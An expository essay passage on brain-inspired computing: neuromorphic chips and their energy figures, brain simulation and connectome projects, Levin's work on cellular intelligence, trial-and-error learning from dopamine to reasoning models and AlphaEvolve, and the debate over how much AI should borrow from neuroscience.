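In most computers, memory and processor are separate, and moving data between them takes far more energy than the arithmetic. A neuromorphic chip places small memories beside many small processors. If it is also event-driven, each processor stays idle until a spike arrives.

Suppose 1,000 units each connect to 1,000 others. An ordinary chip performs a million multiplications. If only 5% of the units spike in a time step, an event-driven chip performs 50,000 additions, and it needs no multiplication because each spike has a value of 1. But if the network takes 20 time steps to reach its answer, the chip performs a million additions in total. The reduction in operations therefore depends on sparse activity and a quick answer.

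Sensors often meet both conditions. The Speck chip includes a camera that reports only changes in brightness, and Xu and colleagues cite a power draw of 0.7 to 15 milliwatts for typical vision tasks. In 2021, Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel reviewed results from the company's first Loihi chip and found that ordinary feedforward deep networks gained little if anything from it. Some recurrent networks that used the timing of spikes ran with orders of magnitude less energy and delay than on conventional processors.

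In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a language model on the newer chip. The model has 370 million weights and doesn't use attention. Each weight is either zero or plus or minus a shared value. The table gives the energy per token, in millijoules, when serving one user at a time.

| Hardware and model | Writing, 500 tokens | Reading, 500 tokens | Reading, 16,000 tokens |
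|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, attention-free model | 405 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Jetson (small graphics chip), 400-million-weight transformer | 723 | 11.7 | 11.5 |
| H100 (data-centre graphics chip), attention-free model | 10,100 | 6.1 | 0.9 |

Loihi 2 did best at writing for a single user. On the long prompt, the H100 used a quarter of the energy, because it can load the weights once and apply them to many tokens at once. A data centre gets a similar advantage when writing for many users at once, but this comparison excludes that case. The Loihi figures are preliminary estimates and should improve. But the model averaged only 39.6% on six language tests, compared with 51.1% for an ordinary model with 500 million weights. The model on Loihi also passes 16-bit numbers between its units instead of simple spikes.

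In 2024 Intel combined 1,152 Loihi 2 chips into Hala Point, a machine with 1.15 billion artificial neurons that draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel reported up to 15 trillion operations per second per watt, without grouping inputs. The test network had only a tenth of the possible connections, about a tenth of its neurons were active, and its input was random noise. These are nearly ideal conditions for an event-driven chip. In SpikingBrain2.0, by comparison, about 36% of possible spikes occur.

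IBM's NorthPole takes only one of the two ideas from the brain, keeping memory beside computation but running ordinary networks without spikes. In 2023 IBM reported that the chip classified 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics chip made with similar manufacturing technology. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a rack of 288 NorthPole cards that uses 30 kilowatts. The rack runs three copies of a language model with 8 billion weights. Each copy serves 28 people, and each person receives a token every 2.8 milliseconds. The whole rack therefore uses about 1 joule per token. This is roughly two and a half times Loihi 2's figure, but NorthPole's model is more than 20 times as large.

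The drawback is the small memory. Each NorthPole chip holds 224 megabytes, compared with 80 gigabytes beside an H100, so one copy of the 8-billion-weight model takes 84 cards. A model with 120 billion weights would need 440 cards in two racks. These set-ups also rely on short contexts, such as 2,048 tokens, because the record of earlier tokens has to fit on the chips too.

SpiNNaker2, developed in Dresden and Manchester, has 152 small general-purpose processors on each chip and can run both spiking and ordinary networks. In 2023 Khaleelulla Khan Nazeer and colleagues used it to run a small event-based language model that performed as well as an older kind of recurrent network. They reported that the chip used much less energy than conventional hardware when processing one input at a time.

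None of these chips had become a standard way to run AI by 2026. IBM still described NorthPole as a research prototype in late 2025. In April 2026, Pan and colleagues wrote that neuromorphic hardware was not yet widely available and that most language models still ran on graphics chips. Zador and colleagues treat large-scale production as a long-term goal and suggest that researchers meanwhile use the efficient AI processors already in smartphones. Those processors may well suit robots better than today's neuromorphic chips, since competition has made them cheap.

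### Twenty watts and fifty gigawatt-hours

A brain that runs on 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years. Zador and colleagues estimate that training a leading language model takes around 50 gigawatt-hours, enough to run about 14,000 brains for that long. However, this compares one person's upbringing with the training of a model that millions of people can use. If 100 million people use the model, each person's share of the training electricity is half a kilowatt-hour, which a brain uses in 25 hours.

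Running the model also takes energy. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, compares the energy people and models use per word. A person speaks about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. Twelve language models on data-centre graphics chips generally used less. The brain's figure includes the energy for everything else it does while a person talks, because it can't switch those functions off. However, models often write thousands of words of reasoning before a short answer, so they can use much more energy per task than the per-word figures suggest.

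The low figures for models also depend on batching, which means processing many users' requests together. The energy per token is roughly

m + k/b

where k is the energy needed to load the weights, b is the number of requests in the batch, and m is the extra energy for each token. If k is 10 joules and m is 0.1, a single user costs 10.1 joules per token, while each of 100 users costs 0.2. A brain can't share its costs in this way, but it doesn't need to. A household robot is in the same position as a brain, which is why the best case for neuromorphic chips is in robots and sensors and not in data centres.

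Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain performs between 3.5 trillion and 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of 170 surveyed AI chips fell below the lower figure, but some using 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reached it. The brain has a much clearer lead in memory. At 4.7 bits per synapse, it could store 59 to 590 terabytes, at least 200 times as much as the largest of those chips.

The comparison also leaves out the energy that went into evolving the brain. Roughly 100 billion people have ever been born. If each of their brains had run for one year, together they would have used as much energy as about 350,000 of these training runs. Nobody knows how much of that energy to count as preparation for a modern brain. But a language model also depends on human brains, because it trains on text that people wrote, so this energy can't simply be added to the brain's side of the comparison.

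Any fixed comparison soon goes out of date. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score is falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Within 18 months, it cost 0.04 cents. Prices are only a rough guide to energy use, since they also reflect competition and cheaper hardware. Still, a neuromorphic chip expected to provide a tenfold saving has to arrive within about a year to keep its advantage, unless it can benefit from the same improvements.

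### The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects

Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss university EPFL in 2005. He planned to measure the types of neuron and their connections, then simulate the tissue on a supercomputer, beginning with a small piece of rat cortex. In 2009 Markram said that a detailed artificial human brain was possible within ten years.

In 2015, Blue Brain published its main result, a simulation of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. The simulation reproduced several patterns of activity seen in real tissue, though the researchers had used statistical rules to fill in most of the wiring. The project received roughly 20 million Swiss francs annually in its later years and ended in 2024. It never simulated a human brain, but it left detailed models and software that other laboratories still use.

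The Human Brain Project was larger. The European Union chose it in 2013 as a ten-year programme that would cost about €1 billion. Markram was among its leaders, and its best-known aim was to simulate a human brain. Hundreds of neuroscientists objected in 2014 to its management and narrow focus, and the project then replaced its leadership and moved away from a single brain simulation. By its end in 2023 it had cost about €607 million, of which the EU paid €406 million. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a shared computing platform, support for the SpiNNaker machines, and personalised brain models that doctors are testing as a guide to epilepsy surgery. These results are useful for medicine and neuroscience but contributed little to general AI.

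The brain simulation projects had computers fast enough to simulate many neurons, but they lacked the measurements needed to decide what to simulate and a test of whether a simulation was thinking or merely active. Connectomes, complete maps of the neurons and synapses in a piece of tissue, have since supplied some of those measurements.

### What the fly and mouse connectomes have allowed

In 2024 a large collaboration published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simulation by giving every neuron the same leaky integrate-and-fire equation. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses and used its likely neurotransmitter to decide whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Activating the simulated sugar-sensing neurons also activated the neurons that extend the fly's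 mouthparts. Experiments on real flies confirmed most of the simulation's predictions about which neurons take part in feeding.

This is an impressive result for such a crude neuron model, and it shows that wiring contains a great deal of information about simple reflexes. But the simulated fly doesn't learn, and its brain is silent until someone activates a neuron.

In the same year, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network from the connections among 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system. They then trained it to detect motion, using backpropagation to find the unknown properties of its cells and synapses. The trained network's activity agreed with the findings of 26 earlier studies. The wiring was a good inductive bias, but the network still had to learn a task before it worked.

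The mouse data are more limited. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about a five-hundredth of the brain, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The researchers had also recorded the activity of tens of thousands of these neurons while the mouse watched videos. Neurons with similar responses were connected to each other more often than expected by chance. A related "digital twin" can predict how the neurons will respond to new videos, but it is a deep network trained on the recordings, not a simulation built from the wiring.

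### Why a wiring diagram isn't a mind

Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but they still can't simulate everything the worm does. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated its neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with.

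A simpler reason is that a connectome shows which cells connect but doesn't directly measure how quickly each one leaks, how strong each synapse is, or how either changes with experience. The leak alone can determine whether a neuron fires. In the run at the start of this section, a neuron with an input of 0.4 never fires when β is 0.5, but fires at the fourth step when β is 0.7. Neuromodulators can also change a circuit's behaviour without changing its wiring, as they do in the crab's stomach. A simulation of a mind would need these properties for billions of cells, as well as the rules by which the brain learns.

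It would also need a body, or a good imitation of one. Zador and colleagues stress that a connectome can't produce behaviour without a way to act on the world. They still think that a coarse simulation of the mouse brain, with its 70 million neurons, is feasible within five years, a primate brain within ten and a working simulation of the human brain within twenty. The connectomes make this timetable more credible than Markram's was in 2009. But no one has simulated even a fly that learns and behaves like a real one, and the human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's.

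## Cells, evolution and trial and error

The fly simulation gave every neuron the same simple equation. Dehghani and Levin think intelligence starts below that level, in single cells and the molecules inside them, and many of their examples have no neurons. A slime mould can find the shortest path through a maze to food, and *Paramecium*, a single-celled swimmer, adjusts its movements to what it senses. They also think trial and error is probably the most fundamental way to gain knowledge. AI already uses trial and error extensively, but it has so far made very little use of the idea that cells are intelligent.

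### Goals at every level

*Collective intelligence* (McMillen and Levin, 2024) describes living things as a "multiscale competency architecture". In this hierarchy of control, cells, tissues, organs and whole animals each pursue goals, and higher levels change the conditions that lower levels respond to without directing every step. A goal here is a state that a system tends to return to after a disturbance, and it needn't involve awareness.

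Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, give two examples from amphibians. Eight to ten cells normally form a cross-section of a newt's kidney tubule. When the cells are enlarged, fewer of them form the same tubule, and when they are enormous, a single cell bends round to form it. In the second example, a tail grafted onto a salamander's side slowly turns into a limb, and the cells at its tip become fingers although nothing is wrong in their immediate surroundings.

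Voltages across cell membranes carry some of the signals that coordinate cells as they build organs. Researchers have made frog embryos grow an eye in the wrong place by injecting them with RNA for certain ion channels. When they injected only a few cells, those cells recruited untreated neighbours to finish the lens. The injection triggered the process, but the tissue produced the eye's detailed structure itself.

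Levin also argues that one piece of living material carries out several computations at once, and that other parts or devices can read each result. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* (Bongard and Levin, 2023) calls this polycomputing. Bongard demonstrated it with a vibrating material of only 30 parts, which computes the logical functions AND and XOR at different frequencies. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, and XOR gives 1 only if exactly one is. Together they can add two binary digits. For 1 + 1, XOR gives the 0 and AND gives the 1 to carry. Polycomputing doesn't require cells, and Bongard and Levin's examples include artificial neural networks, in which one unit often helps to represent several unrelated things.

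### Xenobots and neural cellular automata

In 2020 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Levin and Bongard built the first xenobots. An evolutionary algorithm tried many arrangements of passive and contracting blocks in a simulator, kept the ones that moved best and varied them. The team then built some of the designs from frog skin and heart muscle cells, and several moved much as they had in the simulator. Later xenobots, made of skin cells alone, assembled themselves into balls and swam with tiny beating hairs. In 2021 the team reported that these xenobots also pushed loose cells into piles, some of which grew into new xenobots.

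Bongard and Levin emphasise that these frog cells had no genetic modifications, so the same genome can support a body and behaviour that evolution never selected for. This is a remarkable result about development but weaker evidence about intelligence, because a machine with no intelligence, such as a snowplough, can also make piles, and the search for the first designs ran on an ordinary computer.

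Neural cellular automata bring the idea into software. Alexander Mordvintsev, Levin and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2020. Each cell in a grid holds 16 numbers. Three give its colour, one indicates whether it is alive, and the other 12 have no preset meaning, so cells can use them as signals. At each step, every cell applies the same rule:

s ← s + m · W₂ max(0, W₁p + b)

Here s is the cell's state, a list of 16 numbers. The list p has 48 numbers, which describe the cell's own state and how the states around it change from left to right and from top to bottom. W₁, W₂ and b are learned weights, about 8,000 in total, and m is randomly 0 or 1, so the cells don't all update together. A cell resets to zero if neither it nor any of its neighbours is alive.

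A much simpler rule illustrates growth and repair. Each cell in a row holds a number, and at each step that number moves halfway towards the left neighbour's number if the neighbour's is higher. A row that starts as (1, 0, 0) becomes (1, 0.5, 0) and then (1, 0.75, 0.25). If someone resets the last two cells to 0, the row fills in again.

Mordvintsev's team started with one living cell, ran the rule for 64 to 96 steps, compared the result with a picture of a lizard, and adjusted the weights by backpropagation through all the steps. When training included damaged pictures, the cells learned to regrow missing parts. The cells act locally, but training uses the whole picture and backpropagation, which no embryo is known to use.

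*Evolutionary Implications of Self-Assembling Cybernetic Materials with Collective Problem-Solving Intelligence* replaced backpropagation with an evolutionary algorithm. Evolution was much faster when it altered the rules cells used to build a pattern than when it altered the pattern directly. This supports Levin's view that capable cells make evolution easier, at least for growing simple shapes.

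### Five design principles and their critics

Pezzulo and Levin reduce the biology to five principles. The table gives their account of how AI compares.

| Principle | Nearest equivalents in AI | What they think is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Active learning, self-play | Most learning is passive and has no connection to staying alive |
| Self-assembly from active parts | Modular and self-constructing robots | People still make the parts and decide what they are for |
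| Continuous rebuilding | Continual learning, curriculum learning | People still set the architecture and the training objective |
| Use of physical constraints | Neuromorphic chips, networks with physical laws built in | Wide use outside a few specialities |
| Signalling throughout the system, with control by higher-level goals | – | Goals that change how lower levels work |

They acknowledge that the list is incomplete and mixes different levels of abstraction. The list is best read as a research programme, because the paper doesn't test whether adding any of the principles improves an AI system. Levin's laboratory receives research funding from Astonishing Labs, a company that hopes to work on bio-inspired AI not based on neurons.

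The case for autonomy seems particularly doubtful. An animal has to choose its own goals because nobody supplies them. A machine could learn and do every intellectual task that people can while taking its goals from its users, who may well prefer to set them.

Other critics object to calling cells intelligent at all. In 2018 the philosopher Fred Adams argued that bacteria and plants process information but lack the concepts and beliefs that real cognition requires. On this view, talk of what cells "want" is a metaphor. McMillen and Levin reply that human brains also follow the laws of chemistry, and that describing cells in terms of goals is justified if it leads to better predictions, better control and new discoveries. They use William James's definition of intelligence as reaching the same end by different means. By this test a magnet isn't intelligent, because it stays pressed against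 whatever blocks its path, whereas an animal looks for a way round.

McMillen and Levin defend the vocabulary well as a tool for biologists, and it may help in regenerative medicine, but it gives engineers less guidance. Pezzulo and Levin suggest that even some sorting algorithms may meet James's definition, and engineers can't use a definition that broad to identify what a sorting algorithm would need to become generally intelligent.

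So far this work has produced little AI capability, and nothing close to what ordinary language models can do. Neural cellular automata can grow images and textures and recognise handwritten digits. In 2025 Etienne Guichard and colleagues tested them on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and the automata solved fewer than a fifth, compared with HRM's 40%. Dehghani and Levin mention a project in which evolutionary search improved small networks that predict chaotic systems.

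### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Trial and error works faster if a learner doesn't have to wait for the final result. A chess player who carelessly loses a queen can usually tell that the move was bad long before checkmate. Temporal-difference learning makes this precise. Let V(s) be the learner's estimate of the future reward from state s. After it receives a reward r and reaches a new state s′, its error is

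δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ discounts later rewards, as it did for the Atari agent. Suppose V(s) is 0.4, the next state has a value of 0.7, there is no immediate reward and γ is 0.9. Then δ = 0 + 0.63 − 0.4 = 0.23. With a learning rate of 0.1, V(s) rises from 0.4 to 0.423.

Richard Sutton published the general method in 1988. Meanwhile, Wolfram Schultz was recording from dopamine neurons in monkeys that learned to expect juice after a signal such as a light. The table shows the error that the equation predicts when γ is 1, the juice is worth 1 and the light comes without warning.

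| Trial | δ at the light | δ when juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, juice arrives | 0 | +1 |
| After training, juice arrives | +1 | 0 |
| After training, no juice | +1 | −1 |

The neurons behaved in much the same way. They fired when juice came unexpectedly, later fired at the light instead, and briefly fell silent if the juice didn't come. Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski recognised the match, and Schultz, Dayan and Montague described it in a famous 1997 paper. The match is more impressive because Sutton hadn't derived the equation from dopamine neurons, but the two discoveries weren't completely independent. Sutton and Andrew Barto had drawn on psychologists' studies of how animals learn.

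In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues added causal evidence for the theory. They used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons just as the rats received a reward they already expected, and the rats learned about a cue they would otherwise have mostly ignored. The theory still has rivals. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues reported dopamine signals in mice that better fit one in which animals learn by looking back from a reward to its likely causes.

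### From AlphaGo to reasoning models

Dehghani and Levin contrast the search algorithms of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, with the adaptable intelligence of living things. But AlphaGo also relied heavily on trial and error. After learning from human games, it played against itself, and one of its networks learned to estimate who would win. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. Both programs corrected their estimates using the final result of each game, a method closely related to temporal-difference learning, which uses the next estimate instead.

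Reasoning models apply trial and error to text. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first well-known example, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed method with its R1 model in January 2025. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and software gives each a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each answer then gets a score:

A_i = (r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

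If one of four answers is right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answer more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. The score is again based on actual reward minus expected reward, but the group's average replaces V(s) and there is no V(s′) term. The similarity to dopamine is therefore only in the general principle.

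R1-Zero, a version trained this way without examples of human reasoning, raised its score on a hard school mathematics competition from 15.6% to over 70%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work.

A reward for the final answer has the same weakness as Ashby's single lamp for 1,000 switches, because it doesn't identify which step was wrong. If a model is right a quarter of the time, four attempts have a 68% chance of including a success. If it is right one time in a million, all four will almost always fail, and a group of equally wrong answers gives the model nothing to learn from. The method works because the model has already learned a lot from text. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that, given enough attempts, several models could solve at least as many problems before this training as after it. In those models, trial and error had mainly made existing abilities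 more reliable.

### Evolving programs with language models

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates instead of adjusting one network. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which the candidates are computer programs. The system picks a program from a database, shows it to a language model along with some earlier attempts, and asks for an improvement. It then runs the new program, scores it automatically, and adds it to the database if it is promising.

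AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, known since 1969, took 49. Applying the new method recursively to the blocks of larger matrices compounds the saving, so multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices takes about 10% fewer multiplications. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% and beat it in about 20%. It also recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity through better scheduling and cut the training time of Gemini, the model it uses, by 1%.

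A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported wider uses. The system helped reduce certain errors in DNA analysis by 30%. On a power-grid problem, it raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. Google now regularly uses it to design AI chips.

It is less clear how much of this success comes from evolution. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did worse when it kept showing the language model the same starting program. But *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested a simpler method that builds on working programs chosen at random, without favouring the best. With $20 per problem, this method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an openly available evolutionary system, on six of nine mathematical problems. Restating one problem in a better form improved the answer about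 20 times as much as searching within the old form had. AlphaEvolve still did far better on one of the nine, probably with a much larger budget.

Evolution does better in other tests. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) tested methods for writing programs that manage mobile networks, allowing each method 64 proposals. Evolution kept improving, while repeated prompting gained little after its first few attempts. A finding in *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) may explain some of the disagreement. Rankings change with the budget, and on one task the method that looked worst with one run was best with forty.

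The search can also be wasteful. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied 121 runs of four such systems. About 30% of the lines of code the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The most common kind of edit tuned numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score.

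### Capable parts or capable networks

Mutations in natural evolution are blind, whereas in AlphaEvolve a language model reads the program and proposes a sensible change. Levin (2023), in *Darwin’s agential materials*, argues that natural evolution has a similar advantage because it works with cells that already have abilities of their own. A supporter could therefore count AlphaEvolve as a success for Levin's principle, although the ability that guides its mutations comes from a transformer trained by backpropagation, whose individual units don't repair themselves or pursue goals.

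The same is true of the reasoning models and, apart from the transformer, of AlphaGo. Trial and error has worked on a huge scale inside ordinary deep networks, and engineers needed only the abstract principle to use it. Nobody has yet shown that general intelligence requires cellular organisation, but it could still be useful for machines that must grow or survive damage, which is where neural cellular automata do best.

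## The arguments over copying biology

Engineers made much progress in AI by trial and error while ignoring cells, and researchers have argued for decades about how much more biology AI needs. Many who want more now call their programme NeuroAI, which seeks to use AI and neuroscience to advance each other. Anthony Zador, one of its leaders, told The Transmitter (2024) that the term hardly appeared before the mid to late 2010s.

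### The only working example

The simplest argument for copying brains is that they work. The neuroscientist Renato Duarte writes in *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 2026) that the brain is still the only known system with intelligence in the full, general sense. Anyone who counts GPT-6 Astra as AGI would disagree, but the brain shows that general intelligence can run on 20 watts and develop from one lifetime's experience, which no machine has yet done.

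An existence proof shows that a goal can be reached, but not how many ways there are to reach it. Supporters of NeuroAI therefore also argue that knowledge of the brain narrows the search. Suppose an AI design consists of 30 yes-or-no choices, and only one of the roughly one billion possible designs works. If findings from neuroscience correctly settle ten of the choices, only about a million designs remain.

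This thousandfold saving depends on the hints being right. If each hint has an 80% chance of being right, all ten are right only 11% of the time (0.8^10), and a single wrong one excludes the design that works. The saving also depends on working designs being rare. If a thousand of the billion designs worked, an engineer picking at random would find one after about a million tries without any hints. Real engineers can also do better than random picking by improving designs that partly work. The brain is therefore safer as a guide to what to try first than as a rule about what to exclude.

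### How much does AI owe to neuroscience?

Zador and colleagues argue from history that neuroscience is a good place to look for ideas about AI. They trace artificial neurons, convolutional networks, temporal-difference learning and attention to the brain, and write that each was "a specific computational insight extracted from a specific neuroscience finding". This description fits convolutional networks well. It also fits the artificial neuron, since McCulloch and Pitts were trying to explain the nervous system and, according to Quanta Magazine, laid the foundation for AI by accident. It fits attention poorly, because attention came from work on translation. It doesn't fit temporal-difference learning at all, since Zador and colleagues acknowledge in the same paragraph that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto formalised it independently of the dopamine recordings.

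Zador and colleagues also write that the major architectures came from academic research and that industry only scaled them up. This is wrong about the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. LeCun's early convolutional networks also came from a company laboratory, Bell Labs.

Duarte analyzed citations and found a real and growing but narrow connection between neuroscience and AI. Neuroscience mostly gets tools from AI, and much of what AI gets from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte concludes that very little of how today's AI works comes from neuroscience.

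The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* section published two replies. One reasonably argues that citations may miss influence that people carry from one field to another. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, and Hinton first studied experimental psychology. But a researcher's training doesn't show where a particular idea came from. The other reply points to the rising number of brain-inspired AI papers, but their share of all AI papers could still be shrinking. If such papers went from 500 to 1,000 a year while all AI papers went from 10,000 to 100,000, the share would fall from 5% to 1%.

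David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, has worked in both fields. He co-wrote the 2013 study of context in monkeys, which interpreted brain recordings using a tool from AI, a network trained by backpropagation. The Transmitter's interview with him, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), presents the two fields as having diverged. Its introductory caption suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term and that neuroscience may still contribute to AI in the long term.

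Researchers had much the same argument in public in October 2022, when 27 of them, including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, released the white paper that proposed the embodied Turing test. It stated that progress in neuroscience should continue to drive progress in AI. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience*, the dispute on Twitter concerned how much AI had taken from neuroscience and how much it should take in future. LeCun and the psychologist Gary Marcus stressed that early AI researchers were interested in the brain. In *AI researchers announce NeuroAI agenda*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant noted that a view can have 27 supporters and still be losing popularity. Another replied that several of the 27 helped decide what leading laboratories worked on.

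AI research drew on neuroscience in its early years but has drawn little from it since. Neither period reliably predicts how useful neuroscience will be in the future. Researchers may already have taken the easiest ideas, which would make further gains harder. But when they took those ideas, they didn't have connectomes or recordings from thousands of neurons at once.

### The NeuroAI programme

Zador and colleagues wrote up a workshop that the US National Science Foundation held in August 2025 for about 70 researchers and programme managers. They argue that AI can't interact with the physical world, can't learn as animals do, and wastes energy and data. They think scaling alone is unlikely to close these gaps and propose principles from neuroscience to address them, such as using several memory systems that work at different speeds and designing a robot's body and controller together.

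The gaps are narrower than Zador and colleagues suggest. Robots have done housework in unfamiliar homes, systems can improve after deployment through notes and frequent retraining, and models can use less energy per word than a person speaking. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models could estimate fairly well which of their answers were right. This is evidence against Zador and colleagues' claim that a language model has no internal signal that anything is wrong when it makes something up. Models still make things up, so such a signal isn't enough to prevent it.

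Even where a gap is real, a brain mechanism may not be the best way to close it. Showing that it is would take a separate experiment for each mechanism, but the programme's milestones are mostly things to build, such as robots with withdrawal reflexes within five years and, within 10 to 20, a supercomputer that matches today's large clusters on less than a kilowatt. The programme does call for shared benchmarks of continual learning, which could provide some of the missing tests.

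One of the more specific proposals, from Zador and colleagues, is to give robots a hierarchy of control that works on different timescales, with simple lower levels that engineers can prove safe and higher levels that learn. The brain controls eye movements in a similar way. When you turn your head, a reflex turns your eyes the other way within about 10 milliseconds, too fast for the cortex to be involved. If new glasses make the correction too large or too small, the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, detects the image slipping across the retina and adjusts the reflex over hours or days. The brain then transfers the new setting to the fast reflex circuit.

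An engineer can easily test this proposal by counting how often a robot breaks things with and without the lower level. The proposal also depends less on neuroscience than it seems to, since many industrial robots already have a separate safety system that stops the arm when a person comes too close, whatever the main program is doing.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against building too much into AI is "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Sutton, who published the general method of temporal-difference learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which helped at first. As computation became cheaper, more general methods that could use more of it overtook these programs. Deep Blue, for instance, beat the chess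 champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching an enormous number of moves.

The table uses invented error rates to show how this happens. The design with built-in knowledge starts with half as many errors as the general design, but each tenfold increase in computation removes only 10% of its errors, compared with 25% for the general design.

| Computation | Errors, built-in knowledge | Errors, general design |
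|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 100 | 24.3% | 33.8% |
| 10,000 | 19.7% | 19.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 15.9% | 10.7% |

A researcher who could run only the tests in the first two rows would conclude that built-in knowledge is better. This is a serious problem for supporters of brain-inspired designs, most of which have had only small tests. The important measure is how fast a design improves with scale, which requires tests at several sizes.

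However, the essay was mainly about knowledge of particular subjects, and much of what engineers might copy from the brain isn't knowledge of that kind. Sutton's warning applies to Monty's assumption that the world consists of rigid objects, and to convolution, which vision transformers overtook once they had enough photographs to learn from. But a learning rule or a memory system contains no facts about chess or mugs. It could improve with computation as fast as anything else, or faster, and Sutton's own method drew on studies of how animals learn. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton suggested that language models could be the next example of the lesson, because they depend on human text and systems that learn from their own experience might overtake them.

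### Aeroplanes and birds

One argument against copying biology is that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, so thinking machines may not need to resemble brains. In the 2022 dispute, Andrew Lampinen of DeepMind defended the more general view that engineers can find solutions quite unlike nature's. David Pfau, also of DeepMind, replied that the Wright brothers "were obsessed with understanding how birds flew".

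The history of flight supports both sides of the argument over copying biology. The Wright brothers watched birds twist their wingtips to keep their balance, and controlled their own aircraft by twisting its wings. But they did not copy flapping, which gives a bird both lift and thrust. Aeroplanes became practical only after engineers produced lift and thrust separately, an idea the British engineer George Cayley had sketched in 1799.

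The white paper gives a better reply, which is that aeronautical engineers never aimed at "bird-level" flight, whereas AI researchers aim at human-level intelligence. If engineers wanted a machine to land on a twig in a gust of wind, a bird would be a much better model than an airliner. The goal of human-level intelligence makes human abilities the right standard for testing a machine, but a machine could meet that standard by unfamiliar means.

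The Algorithmic Bridge adds that engineers could stop copying birds only because they had a science of aerodynamics, and that AI has no comparable theory of intelligence. The history doesn't fit this very well. The Wrights flew in 1903, but Ludwig Prandtl didn't publish a practical theory of lift for real wings until 1918. The brothers relied instead on tests of about 200 small wings in a home-made wind tunnel. The article dismisses trial and error, benchmarks and scaling as "a fool's errand" for anyone who wants human-level AI, but four years later those methods had produced models that prove famous conjectures.

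### Slow signals, little energy and a small genome

Brains are made of cells, and some of the brain's features may have evolved to cope with the limits of cells. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, and a person can recognise a picture in a few hundred milliseconds. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Jerome Feldman pointed out that recognition can therefore take no more than about 100 sequential steps, so the brain has to do a lot in parallel. A chip can perform billions of steps a second, so it has more freedom to work in sequence.

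Energy is another constraint. The brain is about 2% of a person's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that the cortex has enough energy to keep only about 1% of its neurons highly active at once. Zador and colleagues, who put the active share at 0.1%, regard such sparse activity as an advantage in itself, because it makes codes more expressive and less sensitive to noise. Sparsity could be both an advantage and a necessity. The use of mixture-of-experts models suggests that some sparsity is worthwhile even when far more energy is available than in a brain, although DeepSeek-V3 uses about 5% of its weights at a time, well above either figure.

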